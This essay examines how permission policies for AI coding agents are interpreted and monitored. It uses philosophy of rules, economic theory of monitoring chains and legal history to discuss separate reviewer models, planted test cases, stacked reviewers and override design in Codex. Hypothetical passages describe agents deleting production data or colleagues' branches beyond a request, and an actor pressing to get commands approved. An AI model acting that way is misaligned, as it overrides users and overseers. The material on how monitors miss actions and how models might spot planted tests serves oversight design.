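Kripke's answer concedes more to the sceptic. He accepts that no fact about you alone makes it true that you mean addition, but argues that other people may still be justified in saying that you do if your answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums. The practice is useful because it helps us decide, for example, which grocers we can trust to count out five apples. Critics object that this solution depends on the community complying with its own rule for saying that people mean addition, and if there are no facts about what accords with a rule, there are none about whether the community complies with this one. It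 is also unclear why a whole community couldn't make the same mistake. Few philosophers now regard the problem as solved, but a sound way to find out whether an interpreter has understood a policy is to compare its verdicts with those of the people who use the policy, beginning with the cases on which they all agree.

Hart argues that every general word has a core of settled uses, without which we couldn't use general words to communicate. If the actor erases the production database when nobody asked for any cleaning up, we don't need a canon of interpretation to see that this is deletion without authorisation.

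Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that words alone settle even a rule's core cases. His example was a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the park rule's purpose hardly extends to it. Agents often meet such cases. An actor that creates a temporary file and removes it a second later has deleted a file without authorisation, but no sensible reader of the rules would object.

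In an article on the Hart–Fuller debate, Frederick Schauer sees a deeper disagreement about how formal law should be, and notes that legal systems may reasonably differ on this. Designers of agents face a similar choice, and they can choose differently for different actions. A deny rule is formal, so it will stop the removal of the temporary file if the pattern matches, whatever the rule's purpose. A model that interprets the rule by its purpose will allow the removal, but it may also misjudge that purpose and allow a deletion it should have stopped.

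### What training and decided cases can supply

Training gives a model dispositions to reach a verdict from a policy, a request and a proposed command, without looking up a rule for reading each rule. It may write out some reasoning first, but at some point it goes from words to a decision without consulting anything further, so the regress stops, as it does in people.

The regress may not stop in the right place. Some philosophers have tried to answer Kripke by equating what a person means with what they are disposed to do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes difficulties with this. One example is Smith, who always forgets to carry when adding and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determined what Smith meant by "plus", 28 would be the correct answer. By the same reasoning, an interpreter that reliably lets actors delete a colleague's branch would be right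 about what "authorisation" means. To call this a mistake, we need a standard outside the interpreter, such as what the user wanted or how the people bound by the policy understand it. Similarly, Kripke argues that whether a machine's output is a malfunction depends on what its designer intended.

Another difficulty is that dispositions are finite, while addition covers numbers too large for anyone to think about. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on a distant star, although nobody could get it there intact, so a person's dispositions might also extend to sums that nobody could carry out. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could stay the same kind of object on the star, whereas a person who added such numbers would need a quite different kind of brain. This matters less for a permission policy, because the requests an interpreter will meet are of ordinary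 size. A developer can test any of them, but it is hard to choose which, because the surprising ones are those that nobody thought of. A model's dispositions are also not entirely steady, since its verdict on the same action can change from one run to the next.

Developers can supplement a policy with decided cases, which helped in Beno's tests. Kant called examples the "go-cart" of judgement, after the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a better account of why examples help and where they stop helping. In law, rules get their content from the cases in which courts apply them. But a case contains far more detail than its outcome depends on, so a later judge needs a rule to pick out the details that matter.

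Suppose the record includes a case where a user said "clean up old branches" and the interpreter blocked a deletion on the server. Another user now says "tidy up my stale jobs", and the actor proposes to cancel a dozen computing jobs. If the interpreter blocked the deletion because the request was too vague for such a drastic action, the new case looks similar. If it blocked the deletion because other people could lose work, cancelling jobs that the user owns and can restart looks different. The earlier case doesn't settle which comparison is right unless somebody recorded the reason for the verdict, and that reason is another rule.

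Caputo therefore treats analogy as incomplete by itself, and adds that rules in ordinary language can't fully specify what to do in new situations either. Caputo proposes combining the two. AI systems would help draft rules together with varied examples of their application, and people would respond to both, so that a model learns which features of a case matter as well as how the case was decided. The regress remains, but fewer misreadings are possible because each has to fit the rule, the example and the stated reason.

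### The actor has the same problem

The regress arises with or without a separate interpreter, so it doesn't count against separation as such. If the actor decides for itself whether "clean up old branches" authorises a deletion, it has to interpret the same vague words under the same policy. If every reading required a further rule, the actor would be as stuck as the interpreter.

When a policy is written as code, software executes a deny rule without interpreting it, and the Tortoise's move of agreeing to every premise and then doing nothing isn't possible. But someone had to interpret the policy to write the code, and any error in it, like those in ToolGuard's generated guards, will recur in every case the rule matches.

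Adding a separate interpreter makes it possible for two readings of a rule to conflict. When an actor interprets its own rules, an eccentric reading may go unnoticed until the actor has deleted something. If a separate interpreter blocks the deletion, the disagreement is some evidence that the request was ambiguous, though an actor may also propose things it has reason to think are forbidden. The system can then ask the user. It also needs someone to have the final say when readings conflict, a role that a lone actor has by default.

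### An attempt to make readers agree

He and colleagues tested two ways of reducing disagreement, both borrowed from law. One gives every reader the same canon of interpretation, and the other rewrites the rule. They used the rules described earlier and 5,000 real chatbot conversations, and readers again judged whether the replies complied.

They measured disagreement as entropy. If a share *q* of readers finds that a reply complies, the entropy is

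−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

It is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve readers and one dissenter, it is 0.41.

To test the canons, He and colleagues used five openly available models as readers and chose the five rules on which these models had disagreed most. Each model judged the replies with no guidance and then under each of twelve strategies. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, another was to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten followed more specific legal canons. On all five rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. Many strategies helped with a rule about minimising unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This uneven benefit is much what Hart would predict, since each model also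 has to interpret the canon.

By default, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings. An interpreter of permissions with this tendency could block too much by reading "deletion" broadly, or allow too much by reading "authorisation" broadly.

To test rewriting, He and colleagues had a single model judge each reply under the twelve strategies in turn, in place of twelve readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings for five other rules, through either repeated prompting or reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement and penalised large edits. The table shows the best results on conversations not used in the rewriting.

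| Original rule for a reply | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.051 |
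| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | "prioritize actions that reduce" long-term risks | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by between 72% and 95%. On the fourth rule, it fell from about the level that one dissenter in every conversation would produce to the level of one dissenter in every twelve or thirteen conversations. Small changes in wording can evidently remove much of the disagreement, at least within one model.

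### Why agreement is not correctness

The first three rewritten rules require less than the originals. If a chatbot gives a user a soup recipe, a literal reader would say that the recipe doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, and a generous one would say that the rule doesn't apply. Everyone can agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture. The disagreement disappears because the rewriting replaces a duty to oppose something with a duty not to support it, and nearly every ordinary reply meets the weaker duty.

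That may or may not be what the rule's author intended. Most of the seven people who checked the new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues use the torture rule to illustrate how meaning can shift. They also acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match the rulemaker's intent. The entropy figures don't show whether the readers converged on "complies" or "does not comply".

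A developer who rewarded only agreement among interpreters could end up with a bad policy. Suppose a user wants 60 of 100 proposed deletions and not the other 40. Under a carefully worded rule, five interpreters might disagree about 20 of the 100, and their majority vote might be right about 90. If the developer replaces the rule with "never delete anything", the interpreters will agree on all 100 and be wrong about 60.

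Agreement among interpreters is still evidence, but its strength depends on how independent their errors are. If three interpreters are each right in about 80% of cases and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If they all make the same errors, it is right about 80% of the time, and the second and third interpreters add no evidence. Models that learned from similar text probably fall between these two cases, and one model in twelve roles must be close to the second.

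Kripke's appeal to the community doesn't justify relying on a panel of models either. The community whose agreement matters for "clean up old branches" consists of the user, the colleagues who own the branches and others who work as they do. If the models agree with one another but not with these people, they have misread the request. The gains that Yang and colleagues got from spelling out a request's scope are more persuasive because the researchers compared verdicts with a list of permitted targets, not only with one another. Disagreement within a panel is still useful, because it shows which requests are likely to be worth interrupting the user to ask about.

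### How developers tell models to read their documents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both have had to decide what a model should do when the text doesn't settle a case. Neither relies on increasingly detailed definitions to resolve such cases.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is mostly explanation, unlike the list of principles from 2023 that He and colleagues adapted. Where it needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, judged by the text, Anthropic's reasons and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. More specific guidelines must fit the constitution's spirit as well as its explicit statements. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to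 create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic intends these prohibitions to operate only in flagrant cases, Hart's core, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing. In less clear cases, which are at the edge in Hart's terms, Claude should use its overall judgement.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should usually treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

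An instruction to seek the most coherent reading is itself a canon, and "coherent" is no more precise than "reasonable". It resembles the legal theory of Ronald Dworkin, who held that a judge should choose the reading that fits past decisions and puts the law as a whole in its best light. Caputo makes a similar comparison between Dworkin's theory and Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, since both use general principles to choose between readings that the existing material leaves open. Judges who follow Dworkin can still disagree, as can two models. But the instruction can be useful without defining every term, because a reader with some trained judgement can use it to decide which considerations to weigh and to rule out readings that fit one sentence but make nonsense of the rest.

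Guiding an agent by values and judgement instead of detailed rules leaves more to the interpreter. An agent trying to finish tidying a repository could coherently justify deleting a colleague's abandoned branch on the grounds that the user values a tidy repository. A separate interpreter with no interest in finishing the job is more likely to notice that the colleague's work has a purpose too. Developers who take this approach therefore have more reason to separate interpretation from action, even though the interpreter will have no final rule that defines what the values mean.

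## Who watches the interpreter, and where can the chain stop?

An interpreter that understands its policy perfectly could still be careless, badly trained or dishonest. A company can appoint someone to check it, but the same doubts apply to the checker, and to whoever checks the checker. Clearer policy wording can't end this monitoring regress, because the doubts are about whoever reads the policy, not about what it means.

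In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. A system of rules can look stable because nobody gains by switching to another permitted move, even though somebody would gain by switching to a forbidden one. Enforcement works only if it makes the forbidden moves less attractive than the permitted ones. But enforcers can make forbidden moves too, and no society has an infinite supply of guards to watch them.

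### The monitor who keeps the surplus

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a way to end the chain of watchers. In their example, two workers lift heavy cargo onto a truck together, and nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each of them lifted. Each is tempted to slack because the other shares the loss, so they need a monitor who watches them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. To keep the monitor from slacking, the workers take fixed wages and the monitor keeps whatever is left over. A monitor who stops watching loses their own money, so nobody has to watch the monitor.

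This works only if the surplus reflects everything that matters. It also gives the monitor a new temptation. If a worker's pay depends on the monitor confirming the effort and comes out of the monitor's own pocket, the monitor can save money by never confirming it.

Any surplus goes to the company that runs the model, not to the model itself, so the company's incentive to check its interpreter depends on whether it bears the losses from mistakes. A company whose own database is at risk has a good reason to check. An airline that keeps the money when its interpreter wrongly refuses a refund has much less reason, unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the mistakes.

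### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz suggests that a finite number of guards could watch one another. One guard protects the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This circle depends on the assumption that watching a guard makes that guard honest. If all three stopped watching at once, none of them would be caught.

Hurwicz relies more on other ways to end the chain. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have the power to stop corruption and ethical standards that keep them from taking part in it. Voters can dismiss an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one of his examples, bribes passed up through several levels of an agency until judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their careers. Some rules can be enforced without a guard, for example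 by a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.

None of these solutions requires paying the last guard, so they apply to models better than the previous one does. A sandbox is like the tyre-slashing device. A model that reports honestly because of its training would be an intervenor, although somebody has to find out whether the training worked. Customers can act as voters by switching products, but only if they learn what the interpreter missed.

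### Planted cases

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a contract that makes a monitor do the work and report honestly, even when checking takes effort and nobody else sees the result. Rahman's 2010 draft explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Ann's solution has three steps:

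1. On some nights, she secretly takes money from the till.
2. Bob reports whether the cash matches the bills.
3. She pays him for reporting a mismatch only if she took money, and for reporting a match only if she did not.

Bob now has to count to know which answer will earn his pay. Suppose counting takes $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money on one night in ten. If he never counts and always reports a match, he loses only the pay for the planted mismatches. That pay must be at least $50 per mismatch, since a tenth of $50 is $5. If Ann takes money on only one night in a hundred, the pay must be at least $500. Rarer tests disturb the business less but need larger rewards, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have a limit.

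The contract also depends on secrecy. In a version with a worker and a monitor, the owner occasionally tells the worker privately to slack, and the monitor has to discover this. If the worker tells the monitor about the instruction, both can avoid their work and still get paid. Organisations use similar tests anyway. The US airport security agency adds images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand the wallets in.

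A developer can plant actions with known answers among those an interpreter reviews, as long as the forbidden ones never run. The developer can then estimate how often the interpreter errs, and retrain or replace it if necessary. The test doesn't give a deployed model a reason to try harder, since the model receives no pay. The planted cases should include permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, and they have to look real, because a model that recognised them might treat them more carefully than ordinary work. The developer also needs many of them. With 100 planted violations, an interpreter whose true miss rate is 17% would usually miss between 10 and 24.

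The chain can stop at Ann because she took the money herself and so knows the answer without having to judge anything. Likewise, a developer who plants a command that erases a production database already knows the right verdict. But a developer who plants "clean up old branches" has to decide what the right verdict is, and may be wrong. Planted cases are therefore good for revealing carelessness about clear violations, but much less useful for testing whether an interpreter reads open-textured rules correctly.

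### Why a longer chain may not help

Strulovici (2021) objects in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that Hurwicz's circle of guards is open to collusion, since each guard indirectly controls the guard who watches them. He also notes that the owner and the worker in Rahman's scheme could collude against the monitor. His own model uses a chain in which a new monitor watches each previous one.

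The chain starts with somebody who may commit a crime. Monitor 1 decides whether to investigate, at a cost, and then either accuses the suspect or reports nothing. If monitor 1 accuses the suspect, monitor 2 can investigate whether monitor 1 had any evidence. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of making it up, monitor 3 can check that accusation, and so on. Investigations sometimes fail, and a monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a payment from the culprit.

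To prevent such deals, the reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the penalty the culprit would pay to avoid. But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the penalty for a false accusation, multiplied by the probability of facing it, must be at least as large as the reward.

Together, these conditions make the rewards grow along the chain. Suppose a monitor who invents an accusation has an 80% chance of being penalised. If monitor 1 earns $1,000 for an accusation, the penalty for inventing one must be at least $1,250. Monitor 2 then needs a reward of at least $1,250 to turn down a bribe from monitor 1, so the penalty if monitor 2 invents an accusation must be at least about $1,563. By monitor 32, the reward exceeds $1 million.

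Strulovici proves that with bounded rewards and imperfect investigations, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully, even in the equilibria where nobody takes a bribe. Because rewards are bounded, the system can't keep some distant monitor honest. The monitor before that one then has no reason to investigate, because the next check won't reveal whether the earlier monitor investigated. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to monitor 1.

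The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. The assumptions fit a firm that a vendor pays to certify the vendor's interpreter, and perhaps the firm's own auditors, better than they fit a model that can't accept money. If training has made a model honest, the chain can end with that model, much as it can end with an ethical person. The developer still has to establish that the training worked, and paying for more monitors is a poor substitute for testing the model.

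### What a second or third reviewer buys

Even honest reviewers make mistakes, so a company might add more of them to catch what the first one misses. Suppose any reviewer can stop an action, and each one misses 17% of forbidden actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of permitted ones, the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code. If their errors are independent, two reviewers will both miss 2.9% of forbidden actions (0.17 × 0.17). The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

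| Reviewers | Misses, independent errors | Misses, half of them shared | Misses, all shared | False blocks, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 9.3% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17% | 1.2% |

"Half of them shared" means that half of a single reviewer's misses are actions that every reviewer would miss. In that case, adding reviewers cannot lower the miss rate below 8.5%. If all errors are shared, extra reviewers add only cost and delay. Three four-second reviews take 12 seconds in sequence. Running them at the same time takes about four seconds, but the company still pays for all three.

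Results described earlier suggest that reviewers' errors overlap a good deal in practice. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers stopped 14% of all commands but only 5% of those that auto mode let through, so they did worse on the commands where a second reviewer was most needed. The old and new versions of Anthropic's interpreter also tended to miss the same Apollo Research attacks, though errors might overlap less between reviewers from different companies.

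Adding reviewers also works badly if each one is weak. On the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, Claude Code's interpreter missed 70% of the forbidden actions it judged and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Even if their errors were independent, three such reviewers would still miss 35% of the forbidden actions and block 68% of the permitted ones.

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of reviewers. If two independent reviewers both have to object before an action stops, false blocks almost disappear, but the miss rate rises from 17% to 31%. An appeal that can only overturn refusals also reduces false blocks but raises the miss rate, so a company that adds one for its users shouldn't count it as extra protection.

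### When to stop adding reviewers

Let *p* be the share of actions that are forbidden, *m* the share of those that the existing reviewers miss, and *H* the harm each one does. The expected harm per action is *p* × *m* × *H*. A new reviewer who catches a share *d* of the remaining misses averts that fraction of the harm. But the new reviewer also wrongly blocks a share *f* of permitted actions, at a cost of *R* each, and costs *c* per action in computing and delay. Adding the reviewer is worthwhile only if

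*p* × *m* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* + *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is forbidden, and each forbidden action does $10,000 of harm. A false block costs $10, and running a reviewer costs six cents per action. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the right-hand side comes to about ten cents.

If errors are independent, a second reviewer prevents $1.41 of harm per action, a third prevents 24 cents and a fourth prevents 4 cents, so the company should stop at three reviewers. If half of the misses are shared, the second reviewer prevents 77 cents and the third only 7 cents, so it should stop at two. If all misses are shared, it should stop at one.

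The chain ends here because another check would cost more than the harm it would be expected to prevent, even though the last reviewer is fallible. Somebody still has to be trusted to estimate *m* and *d*. A vendor that assumes errors are independent without testing this will sell its customers reviewers they don't need. A company may also get more for its money by reducing *H*. If backups limited each harm to $500, the second reviewer would avert only 7 cents of expected harm per action, even with independent errors, and would no longer be worth adding.

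### French judges and the legislature

Adding reviewers doesn't settle who decides when they disagree. One candidate is whoever wrote the rules, who presumably knows what they were supposed to mean. Revolutionary France tried this approach with its courts.

Under a law of August 1790, judges could not make general rules and had to refer to the legislature any statute they thought needed interpreting. The revolutionaries distrusted the old courts. Thouret complained in *Address on the reorganization of the Judicial Power* (1790) that these courts had "revised, amended or rejected the laws". The idea of referring doubts to the lawmaker was older. In *Questi fantasmi*, Ferrara (2023) finds both a compulsory and an optional version in a royal ordinance of 1667.

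The revolutionaries soon added a compulsory version of their own. Late in 1790 they created a court of cassation, which could quash a judgment that contradicted a statute. According to AHJUCAF's *Le jugement des faits relève de l’appréciation souveraine des cours et tribunaux*, the founding law barred it from deciding the merits of a case under any pretext. It had to send the case to another court, which could repeat the reading that the court of cassation had just rejected. If the court of cassation quashed two judgments in the same case and a third court still took the same view, the legislature had to declare what the statute meant before the case could continue.

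Answering such questions took a legislature a lot of work. When the cassation court asked about several articles of a statute from January 1794, a special commission produced a report of nearly forty pages, *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*. Naples had tried something similar in 1774, when it ordered judges to refer new or very doubtful cases to the king. Ferrara writes that cases piled up waiting for an answer, and that Naples abandoned the rules in 1791.

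The clearest record of delay comes from Belgium, which kept compulsory reference after it became independent. In 1840, the courts disagreed about grazing rights in woods, and a third court could not rule until parliament had interpreted the decree, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Exposé des motifs* explains. According to the Belgian Court of Cassation, the interpretive law on when a bankrupt loses control of their property came in July 1846, eight years after the ruling that prompted it.

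The drafters of France's Civil Code wanted judges to decide such cases themselves. Portalis, in *Discours préliminaire du premier projet de Code civil* (1801), told judges to follow a clear law, to study an obscure one closely, and to turn to custom or equity where there was no law. They could interpret a law for the case in front of them but could not issue general rules. *Juge et partie* (Desrayaud, 2019) quotes Portalis's argument that a cautious judge whom others can reverse and punish is less dangerous than a power that answers to no one. But one legislator called the proposal an attack on citizens' rights, and the appeal court in Lyon mocked the prospect of three courts interpreting natural reason three different ways in one case.

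Portalis's side won. Article 4 allows the prosecution of a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Judges could no longer put off a hard case by asking the legislature about it. Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2024) gives the article's original text, with the date 5 March 1803.

Compulsory reference lasted longer. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, a law of 1807 still required an official interpretation after a third conflicting judgment, but the government now supplied it. A law of 1828 let the third court finish the case, and an interpretive law followed for future cases. In 1837, France finally required the third court to accept the Court of Cassation's reading. Farcy's *Bibliographie de l’histoire de la justice française (1789-2011)* lists the statute under a title about the authority of that court's rulings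 "after two appeals".

An agent that sent every doubt to Anthropic, which wrote its policy, would have the same trouble, since Anthropic can't rule on each user's branches. The arrangement of 1828 is a better model. The interpreter decides the case at hand, and the rule's author later clarifies it for everyone. Article 4 has no exact equivalent, because an interpreter that blocks when in doubt has already made a decision, and the branch is still there in the morning. But an agent that has to finish its work overnight can't reasonably be told to ask the author and wait.

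### Final but fallible

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), the US Supreme Court considered when federal courts should re-examine the convictions of state prisoners. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the justices that "we are infallible only because we are final". He doubted that a reversal by a higher court proves that court right, and argued that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

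For example, suppose a trial court and an appeal court each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, and the appeal court's answer always prevails. They disagree in 32% of cases, and the appeal court is wrong in half of those. After the appeals, 80% of the final answers are correct, the same as before. The appeals still end the disputes and give the lower courts one answer to follow, but they improve accuracy only if the appeal court has better information, more time or more skill.

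Having the last word doesn't make an author right either. In the Belgian bankruptcy dispute, parliament's interpretive law sided with the appeal courts against the Court of Cassation, but a later bankruptcy statute broadly adopted the Court of Cassation's view.

People can reconsider an agent's blocked deletion later, but they can't undo a completed one without a backup. The last party in the chain should therefore have to meet a higher standard to approve an irreversible action than to refuse it. The policy should also stay open to correction after the case is closed.

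### Overriding a refusal in Codex

When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, the user can type a command that opens a list of up to ten recent refusals and choose one to approve. The approval covers only that exact action, in the same context, for one retry. Codex passes the approval to the reviewer, which judges the action again. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy bars users from overriding that type of refusal.

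If the reviewer blocked the deletion of the old branches, a user who meant the ones on the server could say so and would probably get the deletion. But whoever wrote the policy has the final say within Codex, and that is the employer if it has set one. Even then, the refusal binds only the agent, so a user with access to the server can still delete the branches by hand from a terminal.

There is a reasonable case for the second review, since Anthropic's experiment showed that a person's approval is weak evidence that an action is safe. However, Codex's users may well pay more attention when they pick a refused action from a list, because that takes more deliberate effort than clicking through a prompt.

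This design is weak because the reviewer has to decide which refusals the user may override, and so interprets the limits of its own authority. If it reads that authority too broadly, the user has no remedy inside the product. The policy's author could reduce this risk by listing a few specific actions that no user can authorise, such as sending customer records outside the company. Software could then carry out any other action that the user approved by name, without asking the reviewer again, but this would include actions that a tired user approved by mistake.

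### Who should have the last word?

The final decision should belong to someone who bears the loss both when an action is wrongly allowed and when it is wrongly blocked, or to someone who answers to those who do. For a user's own files, that is the user. For branches on a shared server, a user who wants a tidy list loses nothing when a colleague's work is deleted, so the decision belongs to the colleague or to someone responsible for both. For customer data, it belongs to the employer, and ultimately to a regulator or court. The actor should never make the final decision, because it has the strongest interest in a "yes". The interpreter should make it only while nobody else is available, and its "no" should then hold until a person returns.

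The last reviewer in the chain needs to receive few enough cases to think about each one. In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of 10,000 actions reached the user, which is manageable. The limits that pause an agent after repeated refusals serve the same purpose if somebody is there to take over.

That person also needs a record of the user's request in the original words, the exact command, the owner of whatever the command would change, and the rule and reasons behind the refusal. The record should also show which version of the policy applied and how many times the actor had already tried. A summary written by the actor can't replace this record, because the actor is trying to get the command approved.

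Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default, which helps users understand refusals. An employer that has final authority over many users would have to collect these transcripts centrally, where neither the actor nor the interpreter can change them. It should read some of the approvals as well as the refusals, because nobody will appeal a wrongly approved deletion until someone notices that the branch is gone.
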